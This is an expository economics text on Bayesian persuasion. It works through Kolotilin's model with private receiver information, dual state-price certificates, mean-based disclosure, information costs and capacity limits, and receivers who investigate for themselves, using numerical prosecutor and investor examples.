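In Kolotilin's introductory example, a school wants an employer to hire a student. The student is a "peach" with probability 0.2 and otherwise a "lemon". The employer hires if she thinks the student is at least as likely to be a peach as a lemon. Unlike the judge, she has private information, which comes from an interview whose result is correct with probability p. The school chooses a grading policy without knowing what the interview result will be.

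Three grades are enough. An A persuades the employer even after a bad interview, a B persuades her only after a good one, and a C never does. The school wastes nothing if an A leaves her belief before the interview at exactly p, because a bad interview then brings it down to 0.5. A B should leave it at 1 − p, so that a good interview brings it up to 0.5, and a C should prove that the student is a lemon. A student with a B has a good interview with probability 2p(1 − p). The school therefore chooses the probabilities of the grades to

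maximise Pr(A) + 2p(1 − p) Pr(B)

subject to p Pr(A) + (1 − p) Pr(B) = 0.2.

The constraint is Bayes plausibility, and Kolotilin reads it as a budget. The prior gives the school 0.2 units of "peach" to spend. Each A uses up p units and returns 1, and each B uses up 1 − p units and returns 2p(1 − p). The return per unit is 1/p for an A and 2p for a B, so the school gives out As and Cs when p is below 1/√2, about 0.707, and Bs and Cs when it is a little higher. (Above 0.8 there are not enough students to spend the whole budget on Bs, and the school mixes As and Bs.)

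A more accurate interview can hurt the employer. If she gets 1 from hiring a peach and −1 from hiring a lemon, her expected payoff drops from 0.117 to 0 as p passes 0.707. Below that point the school persuades her to hire even after a bad interview, so she gains from hiring after a good one. Above it the school stops doing this, and she is indifferent each time she hires.

### The general model

In the general model, the state s and the receiver's private type r are numbers, possibly correlated. If the receiver acts, she gets u(r, s) and the sender gets v(r, s). If she does not act, both get zero. The main assumption is *single crossing*, which means that for every belief about the state there is one threshold type, and exactly the types at or above it act. The sender can then label each message with the threshold it leads to. Kolotilin shows that the model is equivalent to one in which the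 receiver has no private information and picks a number, provided her expected payoff always has a single peak.

The sender chooses a joint distribution φ of messages and states to

maximise ∫ V(r, s) dφ(r, s),

where V(r, s) is his expected payoff in state s when the types above r act. There are two constraints. The states must keep their prior probabilities, and each message r must leave type r exactly indifferent. The second requires that ũ(r, s) average to zero over the states that send r, where ũ(r, s) is u(r, s) times the density of type r in state s. Everything is linear in φ.

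Every linear programme has a *dual*, a second programme whose unknowns are multipliers on the constraints of the original, or *primal*, one. Here the multipliers are η(s), for the prior probability of each state, and ν(r), for the indifference of each threshold type. The dual is to

minimise ∫ η(s) f(s) ds

subject to η(s) + ũ(r, s) ν(r) ≥ V(r, s) for every r and s,

where f is the prior density. Kolotilin proves that a disclosure policy φ is optimal exactly when some η and ν satisfy this inequality everywhere and hold it with equality at the pairs (r, s) that φ uses.

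Full revelation illustrates how to apply the result. If the sender reveals state s, the threshold type r*(s) is indifferent in that state, so ũ is zero there and equality gives η(s) = V(r*(s), s). For a given r, each state then bounds the remaining unknown, ν(r), from below if ũ(r, s) is positive and from above if it is negative. A suitable ν(r) exists if no lower bound exceeds an upper bound, which one can check by comparing states two at a time. Hence full revelation is optimal if and only if, for any two states and any message that could pool them, the sender would rather reveal them than pool them.

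The condition for revealing nothing involves three states. Let r0 be the threshold type under the prior. The sender must prefer pooling all three states at r0 to revealing one and pooling the other two at a different threshold, in the limit as the revealed state approaches the state in which r0 is indifferent. If, for every pair of states, the sender is indifferent between revealing and pooling them, all policies are equally good.

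The convexity test for full revelation in Kamenica and Gentzkow compares every pair of beliefs. Kolotilin's condition has to be checked only for pairs of states, and it is necessary as well as sufficient.

His third result covers *interval revelation*, which reveals the states between two bounds sL and sH, pools everything below sL into one message and pools everything above sH into another. Suppose the sender's payoff V(x) depends only on the expected state x. Write xL and xH for the average states in the lower and upper pools. If sL is below sH, the policy is optimal exactly when

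- V lies on or below its tangent at xL throughout the lower pool, and meets that tangent at sL;
- V is convex between sL and sH;
- V lies on or below its tangent at xH throughout the upper pool, and meets that tangent at sH.

If sL = sH, the revealed interval vanishes. The two tangents must then meet at the common bound, and the upper tangent must be at least as steep as the lower one. In this setting, full revelation is optimal exactly when V is convex, and revealing nothing is optimal exactly when V never rises above its tangent at the prior mean.

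### Where a cost can enter

Kolotilin and Gentzkow and Kamenica solve overlapping problems with different unknowns.

| | Gentzkow and Kamenica | Kolotilin |
|---|---|---|
| Object chosen | Distribution of posteriors, τ | Joint distribution of messages and states, φ |
| Constraints | Posteriors average to the prior | States keep their prior probabilities; each message leaves its threshold type indifferent |
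| Receiver's response | Already contained in v̂ | One of the constraints |
| Proof of optimality | Height of the concavification at the prior | Multipliers that satisfy the dual, with equality where φ is used |
| Place for a cost | Subtracted from v̂ at each posterior | Subtracted from V(r, s) for each message and state |

The last row matters most here because a separable cost is linear in τ but generally not in φ. The posterior after message r is the list of probabilities φ(r, s) divided by their total, and applying a curved price function to this posterior gives a cost that cannot be written as a weighted sum of the φ(r, s) with fixed weights. If the price function is convex, the costly version of Kolotilin's programme is still a convex problem, which standard numerical methods can solve, but his pairwise conditions no longer follow. They do still follow when the price of a posterior depends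 only on the number that labels the message, as happens when payoffs and costs both depend only on the posterior mean.

For separable costs in general, the better choice is to keep linear programming and use τ as the unknown.

### State prices

With net value n(μ) = v̂(μ) − κ(μ), the sender's problem is to

maximise Σ_μ τ(μ) n(μ)

subject to Σ_μ τ(μ) μ(ω) = μ0(ω) for every state ω, and τ(μ) ≥ 0.

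There is one unknown for each belief and one constraint for each state. (Adding the constraints over the states shows that the probabilities sum to one.) Separability makes the objective linear, since n(μ) is then a fixed number that does not change with the rest of τ. The dual has one unknown for each state, the *state price* p(ω), and one constraint for each belief:

minimise Σ_ω μ0(ω) p(ω)

subject to Σ_ω μ(ω) p(ω) ≥ n(μ) for every belief μ.

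In the 2019 version of *The Persuasion Duality*, Dworczak and Kolotilin explain the pair of programmes using the example of a producer and a wholesaler. The states are raw materials, and the prior is the producer's stock of them. Each posterior μ is a production process that uses the materials in the proportions μ and earns n(μ). The producer chooses the plan that uses up the stock and earns the most. The wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock as cheaply as possible, but has to offer prices at which no process earns more than the wholesaler would pay for its materials.

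*If the state prices satisfy the dual constraint, and the average price equals the net value at every posterior that a signal uses, then that signal is optimal.* To prove this, take any Bayes plausible τ′. Its value to the sender is

Σ_μ τ′(μ) n(μ) ≤ Σ_μ τ′(μ) Σ_ω μ(ω) p(ω) = Σ_ω μ0(ω) p(ω).

The inequality is the dual constraint, and the equality holds because the posteriors average to the prior. So no signal is worth more than the average state price at the prior. A signal reaches this bound if all its posteriors satisfy the constraint with equality.

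Kolotilin's η is also a set of state prices. For a belief μ with threshold type r, we can average his dual constraint over the states with weights μ(s). Type r is indifferent at this belief, so the term with ν averages to zero, leaving the constraint on state prices for free information. The extra multiplier ν lets him check pairs of states instead of all beliefs.

### Checking the entropy example

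With two states, the average price is a straight line in μ, running from the price of innocence at μ = 0 to the price of guilt at μ = 1.

Take the prosecutor with prior 0.3 and a cost of k = 2 times the fall in entropy, whose best posteriors were 0.102 and 0.5. The net value is −0.561 at the first and 1.165 at the second, so the prices must solve

0.898 p(innocent) + 0.102 p(guilty) = −0.561,

0.5 p(innocent) + 0.5 p(guilty) = 1.165.

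The solution gives prices of −1.006 for innocence and 3.335 for guilt. The line is tangent to the concave piece of the net value below 0.5, and above 0.5 it rises while the net value falls, so the dual constraint holds at every belief. The average price at the prior, 0.297 using unrounded prices, is therefore the most the prosecutor can get from any investigation.

The price test also detects a wrong guess. Suppose the prosecutor kept the posteriors that are best when information is free, 0 and 0.5. The line through those two points gives prices of −1.222 and 3.551, with an average of 0.210 at the prior. At a posterior of 0.1, however, the net value is −0.572, which is above the line's height of −0.744. The prosecutor can therefore look for an improvement by raising the lower posterior above 0. He can also bound his loss without solving the problem. The net value exceeds the line by at most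 0.176, near a posterior of 0.084, so adding 0.176 to both prices makes them satisfy the dual constraint. No signal can then be worth more than 0.386.

If κ is convex, the test takes one numerical search for each of the receiver's actions, even with many states, instead of a separate check at every belief. For a given action, the sender's gross payoff is linear in μ. Net value minus average price is therefore concave on the set of beliefs at which the receiver takes that action, and ordinary numerical methods can find its maximum.

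### Two versions of the same prices

The state prices −1.006 and 3.335 go with the simple price function k[H(0.3) − H(μ)]. Measuring from the tangent to H at the prior instead leaves each signal's cost unchanged, but tilts the graph of n and the line over it by the same amount. The state prices become −0.497 and 2.148, which certify the same signal and still average 0.297 at the prior.

The difference matters for working out how the sender's payoff responds to the prior. Dworczak and Kolotilin (2023), in *The Persuasion Duality*, prove that the optimal prices form a *supergradient* of the concavification at the prior, meaning the slopes of a plane that touches it there and is nowhere below it. Their result holds the payoff at each belief fixed while the prior moves, but under an entropy cost the prior also changes the cost of each posterior. The first pair of prices differ by 4.34, so if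 they gave the right rate, raising the prior from 0.30 to 0.31 would gain the prosecutor 0.043. The actual gain is about 0.027, in line with the gap of 2.65 between the second pair. For a uniformly separable cost with a smooth H, the tangent version always gives the right rate.

The tangent version also leads from prices back to posteriors. When the judge acquits, the prosecutor's gross payoff is zero, and tangency under an entropy cost reduces to

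μ(ω) = μ0(ω) exp(−p(ω)/k).

For guilt this is 0.3 × exp(−2.148/2) = 0.102, as it should be. Her own threshold of 0.5, not the formula, fixes the posterior at which she convicts. *Modeling information acquisition* develops this route for a person who learns for her own use. Getting posteriors from prices requires the convex conjugate of the price function, a function whose slopes are the posteriors. The conjugate has a simple formula for entropy, but according to the paper, none is known for the log-likelihood ratio cost.

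### When state prices exist

Dworczak and Kolotilin show that the primal has a solution and that the two programmes have the same value for any bounded, upper semicontinuous payoff function (one whose value at a point is never below the limit of its values at nearby points). This covers net values as well as gross ones, and they mention information acquisition as an application. Prices that attain the common value exist exactly when a small change in the prior cannot raise the sender's best payoff at an unlimited rate.

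Prices that pass the test always exist when there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them positive probability. With infinitely many states they may not exist, for the same reason that the graph of √x has no tangent of finite slope at zero. They do exist if the payoff is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. Entropy violates this condition because its slope is unbounded near certainty, so with a continuum of states one has to find the prices rather than assume they exist. Any prices that pass the test still prove optimality, because that part of the proof needs none of these assumptions.

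### When state prices are unique

The entropy example has only one pair of prices for a given version of κ, because the line must pass through two given points. If the sender uses fewer posteriors than there are states, the line or plane may not be fixed, so more than one set of prices may work. De Oliveira and Mensch work out which separable costs prevent this. They study a decision maker who chooses between menus of options, knowing that she can buy information before picking from the menu, and they impose two axioms.

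- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If two menus are each worth no more than the options they have in common, then combining the two menus adds nothing either.
- *Ignorance equivalence.* For every menu there is a single option, with its own payoff in each state, that is exactly as good as the menu and adds nothing when it joins the menu.

The payoffs of the ignorance equivalent are the state prices, in the version where κ is never negative and zero at the prior. The prosecutor's ignorance equivalent would be a bet that pays 2.148 if the defendant is guilty and loses 0.497 if he is innocent. The prosecutor would be indifferent between holding this bet without investigating and running the best investigation.

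De Oliveira and Mensch prove that three conditions are equivalent: preferences satisfy both axioms, the cost is separable with a *joint-directionally differentiable* price function, and every menu has a unique supporting plane. A plane that touches κ at a kink can tilt. Joint-directional differentiability rules out any set of posteriors whose weighted average can equal the prior and where the kinks in κ all allow the same tilt without changing the plane's height at any of those posteriors. With two states, it requires only that κ have no kink at the prior. Entropy, residual variance and the log-likelihood ratio cost satisfy it.

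Their example of a failure has a prior of 0.5 and the price function |μ − 0.5| + (μ − 0.5)². The decision maker starts with an option that always pays zero. One new option has an expected payoff of 2.5μ − 21/16, and another is its mirror image. Neither adds value on its own, because the information needed to use it costs as much as the payoff gained. If she has both, she should learn the state, and the menu is worth 7/16. (The paper gives 3/8, but the payoff at certainty is 19/16 and the cost is 3/4.) The kink allows a different supporting line for each new option, but no single line works for both.

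The theorem covers a decision maker who acts on her own information, so her gross payoff is convex in her belief. A sender's payoff can jump, and then a smooth cost does not guarantee unique prices. If the prior in the trial is exactly 0.5 and the entropy cost has k = 2, the judge convicts without an investigation and the prosecutor buys no investigation. Every line through the top of the jump with a slope between 0 and 4.34 passes the test. The two prices always average 1, and they range from 1 and 1 to −1.170 and 3.170.

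### A cost with a kink at the prior

The cost λ|f2 − f1| shows the other source of multiplicity, because its price function at the prior of 0.3, λ|μ − 0.3|/0.42, has a kink there. As long as λ is below 1.05, the prosecutor keeps to the posteriors 0 and 0.5 and nets 0.6 − 4λ/7. The line through the two points gives the prices

p(innocent) = −0.714λ and p(guilty) = 2 − 0.238λ.

At λ = 0.5 they are −0.357 and 1.881, which average to 0.314 at the prior.

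For λ above 1.05 he buys no information, and his net value at the prior is zero. A supporting line must then pass through zero at 0.3. Its slope can be at most 2.381λ, so that it stays above the net value to the left of the prior, and must be at least 5 − 2.381λ, so that it clears the jump at 0.5. These limits coincide at λ = 1.05 and move apart as λ grows. At λ = 1.5 the slope can be anything from 1.429 to 3.571, so the prices range from −0.429 and 1.000 to −1.071 and 2.500. Each pair averages to zero at the prior and proves that buying nothing is optimal.

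Any of the price pairs can certify a signal equally well, but the choice of pair affects any calculation that uses the prices as measurements, such as what a new option would be worth to the prosecutor.

### When only the mean matters

In many applications, the state is a number and payoffs depend only on its expected value, for example when a risk-neutral buyer considers a product of unknown quality. *Persuasion and Matching* (2025) reports that most progress on optimal disclosure has been in the special case where both parties' utilities are linear in the state. The sender can then choose a distribution G of posterior means instead of a distribution of posterior beliefs.

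A distribution of posterior means can average to the prior mean and still be infeasible. Let the state be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose the sender wants a posterior mean of 0.7 as often as possible. The averaging constraint alone would allow this with probability 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.714, with a mean of 0 the rest of the time. But the posterior mean is 0 only if the receiver is certain that the state is 0, and that state has probability zero. The sender does best by pooling all states above 0.4, which gives a mean of 0.7 with probability 0.6.

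The exact requirement, which Kolotilin proves, is that G be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the prior distribution F0. One gets such a distribution by pooling states and replacing them with their average. In terms of cumulative distribution functions,

∫₀ˣ G(t) dt ≤ ∫₀ˣ F0(t) dt for every x, with equality at x = 1.

Dworczak and Martini (2019), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Persuasion*, supply a price test for this problem. They imagine an economy in which the sender is a consumer who buys posteriors, the prior is her endowment, and a firm can garble the state. A distribution G is optimal if there is a price function P on posterior means with four properties, which *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) sets out in this form:

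- P is nowhere below the sender's payoff;
- P is convex;
- P equals the payoff at every mean that G uses;
- P has the same expected value under G as under F0.

The proof is similar to the earlier one. For any feasible G′, the expected payoff is at most the expected value of P under G′. That value is at most the expected value of P under F0, because pooling never raises the average of a convex function. G reaches this bound by the last two properties.

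State prices gave a straight line or flat plane over the beliefs, but P can bend because many beliefs share the same mean. In their 2019 version, Dworczak and Kolotilin define the price of a mean as the lowest price of any mixture of states that produces it. This function is convex, since combining two such mixtures is one way to produce a mean in between. P must be straight on any interval where the contraction constraint is slack, and *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) uses this condition to test whether observed disclosures could be optimal. Kolotilin's conditions for interval revelation describe such a P, made up of a tangent, the payoff function itself and another tangent.

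### Costs that depend on the mean

Mensch and Malik (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, study the costs that fit this method. A cost is *posterior-mean separable* if it equals the expected price of the posterior mean:

cost = c(x0) − E_G[c(x)],

where x0 is the prior mean and c is concave. The leading case is proportional to the variance of the posterior mean, which equals the expected fall in the variance of the state. The sender subtracts this price from his payoff at each mean and applies the test to the difference. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) does so for a buyer who pays to learn her own taste for a product. Mensch and Malik report the main consequence: the monopolist who sells to her lowers quality even for the customer with the highest valuation, whom standard theory exempts.

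For an example, let the state be uniform on [0, 1], let the receiver act if her posterior mean is at least 0.7, and let the sender get 1 if she acts. A signal costs k times the variance of the posterior mean, so the net value is

n(x) = 1 − k(x − 0.5)² if x ≥ 0.7, and −k(x − 0.5)² otherwise.

The sender never pays to push the mean above 0.7, and below that he pools everything to save money. He therefore uses two messages. Suppose the mean is 0.7 with probability q. The other mean must then be 0.5 − 0.2q/(1 − q) to keep the average at 0.5. The variance works out at 0.04q/(1 − q), and the sender's payoff is

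q − 0.04kq/(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − q = 0.2√k, or q = 1 − 0.2√k. Since q cannot exceed 0.6, this formula applies only when k is at least 4, and q stays at 0.6 for smaller k. It reaches zero at k = 25.

| k | Lower mean | Probability of action | Cost | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.367 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
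| 16 | 0.450 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 25 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The price test confirms both regimes. For k between 4 and 25, P is a straight line, tangent to n at the lower mean and passing through the top of the jump at 0.7. At k = 9 it is P(x) = 2.4x − 1.04, and its value at the prior mean is 0.16, the sender's payoff. For k below 4, P has a corner at 0.4, where the two pools meet. Its slope is 0.6k on the left, where it is tangent to n at 0.2, and (1 − 0.07k)/0.3 on the right. P is convex only if the right-hand slope is at least as large as the left-hand slope, which simplifies to k ≤ 4. So the corner disappears at k = 4, where the sender also starts to accept fewer actions.

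Up to k = 4, a higher cost lowers the sender's payoff without changing what the receiver learns, because the contraction constraint binds. If the state could only be 0 or 1, with equal probability, the sender would start at an action probability of 0.714 and reduce it from about k = 2. From k = 4 onwards, the two problems have the same solution.

Assuming that the cost is posterior-mean separable makes the problem tractable but less realistic. At k = 9, the sender can get his two means by testing whether the state is above 0.4 and changing a third of the favourable results to unfavourable at random. He can get the same distribution of means by reporting exactly whether the state is between 0.5 and 0.9. A posterior-mean separable cost must therefore be the same for both, although the expected fall in entropy is 0.291 for the noisy test and 0.673 for the exact one. Learning whether the state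 is within 0.25 of the middle would have zero cost, since the mean is 0.5 either way. The assumption fits best when people measure only the mean, as in an appraisal that returns a single estimate.

The test extends to several dimensions. Wang (2026), in *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, considers product recommendations with a state uniform on the unit square and a payoff of x1x2, the product of the two posterior means. Revealing everything and revealing nothing both give the sender 0.25. The unique optimum is to reveal only the sum of the two coordinates, which gives the sender 7/24, about 0.292. The function P(x) = (x1 + x2)²/4 can be used to verify that this signal is optimal. P is convex and exceeds the payoff by (x1 − x2)²/4. This difference is zero at every posterior mean the signal produces, because symmetry makes the two coordinates' means equal once the sum is known.

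The same certificate also works with a variance cost. If the cost is k times the sum of the variances of the two posterior means, we subtract k(x1 + x2 − 1)²/2 from P. The new P remains convex as long as k is at most 1/2, so up to that point the sender still reveals the sum, and his payoff is 7/24 − k/12. This payoff falls to 0.25 at k = 1/2. For any higher k, the net value is concave and he reveals nothing.

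## Capacity limits, added constraints and receivers who learn for themselves

Sometimes a sender faces a limit on information instead of a cost for it. A prosecutor with hundreds of cases may get only a few minutes with the judge for each, or a form with one box to tick. Separability helps here too, because a limit on the expected value of a function of the posterior can be turned into a cost.

### Many cases and a narrow channel

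Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, study a sender who faces n independent copies of the same persuasion problem. He can send only k symbols in total, through a channel that may corrupt them. He commits to a rule for choosing the symbols based on all n states, and the receiver then takes one action per copy.

Information theory describes such a channel by its *capacity* C, the most that one received symbol can lower expected entropy about the symbol sent. A noiseless channel with two symbols has a capacity of one bit, which is 0.693 in the natural units (nats) used for entropy so far. Le Treust and Tomala prove that the sender's average payoff per copy is at most the value of this problem:

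maximise E_τ[v̂(μ)]

subject to E_τ[μ] = μ0 and H(μ0) − E_τ[H(μ)] ≤ (k/n)C.

The second constraint caps the expected fall in entropy, or the *mutual information* between state and message. The bound holds because k uses of the channel can carry at most kC of information under any coding rule, which is (k/n)C per copy on average. If n and k grow in a fixed ratio, the sender can get as close to the bound as he likes. He picks the message he would like to send about each copy, then uses Shannon's coding methods to encode all the messages in the symbols. The receiver can decode most of the messages, and the harder part of the proof shows that her beliefs end up close to the intended ones.

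Their example is a firm pitching projects that are equally likely to be good or bad. Investors approve a project if its probability of being good is at least 7/8. With unlimited communication, the firm gets 4/7 of its projects approved. Suppose it can send only one yes-or-no message for every two projects. If it uses the message on one project and ignores the other, it gets 2/7 approved. It does better by saying "yes" whenever both are good, with probability 1/6 when exactly one is, and never when neither is. After a "yes", each project has a 7/8 probability of being good, so the investors approve both, and the approval rate is 1/3. Coding many projects together brings the rate close to 0.519.

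### The multiplier as an entropy price

To solve the capped problem, write c̄ for the cap and add t times the unused capacity to the sender's payoff, for some number t ≥ 0:

E_τ[v̂(μ)] + t(c̄ − H(μ0) + E_τ[H(μ)]) = E_τ[v̂(μ) + tH(μ)] − t(H(μ0) − c̄).

This addition does not lower the payoff from any signal within the cap, so the maximum over all signals is an upper bound on the sender's best payoff under the cap. This maximum equals the concavification of v̂ + tH at the prior, minus t(H(μ0) − c̄). Le Treust and Tomala prove that the lowest of these bounds, over all t, equals the best capped payoff. At the t that gives this lowest bound, the sender thus solves the same problem as if each unit of entropy reduction lowered the payoff by t. This t is the *shadow price* of capacity, meaning its marginal value, and it is zero if the cap does not bind.

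If the cap in the trial is 0.100 nats, the shadow price is 2 and the prosecutor chooses the posteriors 0.102 and 0.5, as he did under an entropy cost with k = 2. His payoff is now the full conviction rate of 0.497, because no cost is subtracted for capacity within the cap. One noiseless yes-or-no message for every seven defendants provides roughly this capacity. The investigation that is best when information is free lowers entropy by 0.195 nats, so a cap above that does not bind. With enough defendants, one message for every three is therefore enough to bring the conviction rate close to 60 percent.

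Le Treust and Tomala see their result as a justification for entropy costs, because entropy follows from the coding problem instead of being assumed. But the result doesn't justify a fixed price per unit of information, because the shadow price changes with the prior. If the prior falls to 0.2 and the cap stays at 0.100, the shadow price falls to about 1.7 and the lower posterior to 0.083. With a fixed price of 2, the posteriors would not have changed. The result also depends on coding many cases together. If a channel corrupts a quarter of its yes-or-no symbols, a firm with one project and one symbol can never raise the investors' belief above 3/4, so they never approve. With many projects and one symbol per project, the approval rate approaches 0.298.

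### Why a constraint can require an extra posterior

Suppose now that the investors can choose between two projects, exactly one of which is good, and will back either one if they are at least 7/8 sure it is good. The noisy channel's capacity is 0.189 bits per decision. The best signal with two posteriors again succeeds with probability 0.298. Le Treust and Tomala show that three posteriors, 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8, raise this to 0.413. Leaving the investors' belief at 1/2 uses no capacity, while moving it to 1/8 or 7/8 uses 0.456 bits, so the firm can move it 41 percent of the time.

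*Constrained Information Design* (Doval and Skreta, 2021) reconciles this with the rule that a sender needs no more posteriors than there are states. For a given t, two posteriors are enough to maximise the sender's payoff net of t per bit of capacity used. But t is itself part of the solution, and at the right t several signals may be equally good, only some of which respect the cap. Here the right t is 2.19 per bit, which makes the firm indifferent between saying nothing, which leaves the capacity unused, and always moving the investors' belief to 1/8 or 7/8, which exceeds it. Only a mixture of the two uses exactly the available capacity.

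Doval and Skreta extend the analysis to K constraints, each requiring the expected value of some function g_l of the posterior to equal a number γ_l or to be at least γ_l. They attach K extra numbers to each belief, one per constraint, and define the sender's payoff as v̂(μ) if each number is at most g_l(μ) (or equal to it, for an equality) and as minus infinity otherwise. Concavifying this function in the larger space solves the constrained problem. By Carathéodory's theorem, the solution needs at most N + K posteriors when there are N states, and inequalities that do not bind add nothing to the count. The pricing step also carries over. The constrained payoff is the lowest value, over multipliers t_l, of

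concavification of (v̂ + Σ_l t_l g_l) at μ0, minus Σ_l t_l γ_l,

where the multipliers on inequalities cannot be negative.

If the sender also has a separable cost, n replaces v̂. A fixed budget for a separable cost is another constraint of this kind. Some budgets are constraints of this kind even when the cost is not separable. For example, a ceiling on (f2 − f1)² is equivalent to a ceiling on |f2 − f1|, which is separable.

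In one of Doval and Skreta's examples, the judge has time either to hear the prosecutor or to consult a source of her own. To be heard, he must offer an investigation that serves her at least as well as that source. Suppose her source would let her reach the right verdict 80 percent of the time, while the prosecutor's usual investigation gives her only 70 percent. He still proves innocence whenever she acquits, so she convicts every guilty defendant, and each conviction beyond the guilty 30 percent is an error. Her accuracy is therefore 1.3 minus the conviction rate. To raise it to 0.8, he must lower the conviction rate to 0.5, with posteriors of 0 and 0.6.

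Two posteriors are enough in this example despite the constraint. Doval and Skreta infer this from the fact that two posteriors attain the maximum at every multiplier, but the same is true in the example of investors choosing between two projects, where three posteriors are needed. Two are enough here because, at a multiplier of 1, every upper posterior between 0.5 and 1 is equally good, so the prosecutor can raise the upper posterior until the judge is willing to listen.

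### Minimum and maximum disclosure

A regulator may require a minimum amount of disclosure without specifying it numerically, for example by demanding at least as much information as some standard report provides. When only the posterior mean matters, such a rule restricts the integral of the distribution function at every point. This imposes infinitely many constraints, so the bound of N + K does not help. Augias and Uhe (2025), in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals*, solve this problem with both a minimum and a maximum. The integral of the chosen distribution function must lie between two convex curves, where the lower curve is the integral for the least informative distribution allowed and the upper curve is the integral for the most informative.

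They consider a sender whose payoff V is convex for low means and concave for high ones. With no limits, he reveals every state below a cutoff and pools the rest. With limits, he discloses as much as he is allowed below a cutoff x*, and the integral then follows a straight line until it meets the lower curve at a point h. Above h he discloses only the minimum. The optimal cutoff satisfies

∫ (x − x*) V″(x) dx = 0, integrated from x* to h.

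Integrating this condition by parts shows that the tangent to V at h must pass through V at x*. A stricter minimum raises the lower curve, so the straight line meets it sooner and h falls. The tangent at a lower h is steeper and meets the convex part of V further to the right, so x* rises. A stricter minimum therefore leads the sender to reveal more states fully, beyond what the rule itself requires.

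### A judge who can investigate for herself

In Matysková and Montes (2021), *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, the sender's information is free, but the receiver can acquire more at a cost after seeing it. This cost is uniformly posterior separable. It equals λ times the expected reduction in a strictly concave function H, starting from the receiver's belief after she sees the sender's information.

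The sender can restrict attention to beliefs at which the receiver learns nothing more, so he doesn't have to work out what she would learn from every belief. The argument has two steps. First, after learning optimally, she never wants to learn again. If she did, she could have planned both rounds from the start at the same total cost, because a uniformly separable cost adds up over steps, and this would have been better than the plan she chose. Second, if the sender would leave her at a belief from which she would choose to learn more, he can instead give her the same information himself at no cost. She then stops at the same final beliefs and takes the same actions, so his payoff is unchanged and she avoids the cost of learning.

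The sender therefore concavifies v̂ using only the beliefs at which the receiver acts at once. These form one *non-learning region* for each action. Matysková and Montes show that he needs only the corners of these regions. With an entropy cost, the receiver takes action a without learning exactly when

Σ_ω μ(ω) exp([u(a′,ω) − u(a,ω)]/λ) ≤ 1 for every other action a′,

where u is her payoff. These conditions are linear in μ, so each region has finitely many corners, and the sender can compare a finite list of signals even when there are many states.

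The conditions mean that the judge convicts at once if her belief in guilt is at least 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ)). The prosecutor's best posteriors are 0 and this new threshold.

| λ | Upper posterior | Probability of conviction | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.622 | 0.482 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.410 | 0.890 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.341 | 0.959 |

The judge gains from being able to investigate, even though she never does. At λ = 2, she would not investigate at the prior of 0.3 if the prosecutor told her nothing. But she would if he left her with a belief of 0.5, so he has to offer stronger evidence.

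Making learning easier for the receiver, by lowering λ, never benefits the sender, because the non-learning regions shrink and leave him fewer posteriors to choose from. With two states and two actions, it also never hurts the receiver, provided that the sender gains from persuasion at every λ and a further condition rules out ties.

With more actions, it can hurt her. In Matysková and Montes's example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. The sender wants this number to equal the state, and the receiver wants it to equal twice the state. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the number chosen and the number that player wants. If the receiver learned the state, she would choose −2 or 2, which is too extreme for the sender, so he leaves her just uncertain enough to choose −1 or 1.

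If the receiver cannot learn for herself, the sender moves her belief to 0.125 or 0.875, and her payoff is −2. At λ = 15, she would respond to those beliefs by learning more and sometimes choosing an extreme action, so he moves her belief only to 0.156 or 0.844, and her payoff is −2.25. At λ = 6, her payoff is −2.67. Just below 6, he can no longer get her to choose a moderate action, so he reveals the state and her payoff jumps to 0. As λ falls from infinity to 6, making it easier for her to learn leaves both of them worse off.

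The result that the receiver never learns for herself depends on the form of her information cost. Matysková and Montes give an example in which the cost of information falls as her belief becomes more precise, and the sender strictly prefers to let her learn. The same can happen if she has access to only one kind of test. Suppose the judge can order a test that is right 80 percent of the time, for a negligible fee. If the prosecutor chose his signal so that she never used the test, he would get a conviction rate of 0.375. He can instead bring her belief to 0.2 with probability 5/6 and to 0.8 with probability 1/6. At 0.2 she orders the test, and a positive result raises her belief to 0.5, so she convicts. This increases the conviction rate to 0.433.

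### A sender who has seen the file

Suppose the prosecutor has read a police file before he chooses the investigation, and the judge has not. The prosecutor's *type* is his belief after reading the file, say 0.2 or 0.4. The judge now learns from the prosecutor's choice of investigation as well as from its result. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* analyses this case for two states and two actions, assuming that even the most optimistic type's belief would be too low for a conviction.

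The cost is the expected fall in a measure of uncertainty, starting from the sender's own belief. It therefore depends on his type even if the investigation is the same. The paper derives the measure from a prosecutor who samples evidence piece by piece, where incriminating and exculpatory pieces may differ in cost. If μ is his belief in guilt, the investigation costs him

C_g μ D(guilty‖innocent) + C_b (1 − μ) D(innocent‖guilty),

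where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and C_g and C_b reflect the costs of incriminating and exculpatory evidence. When they are equal, this is the Wald cost.

If C_g and C_b are both 0.1, the investigation that moves a belief of 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5 costs 0.055 for the type with belief 0.2 and 0.053 for the type with belief 0.4. If C_g is 0.2 and C_b is still 0.1, the costs are 0.064 and 0.072. The type with belief 0.4 now has the higher expected cost because he expects to find more incriminating evidence.

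This affects whether a strong investigation can show that the file was incriminating. To narrow down the equilibria, the paper assumes that the judge attributes an unexpected choice to the type with the most to gain from it. If incriminating evidence is not too hard to obtain, the types choose different investigations. The more optimistic type chooses one at least as informative as he would if the judge had seen the file, which deters the other type from copying him.

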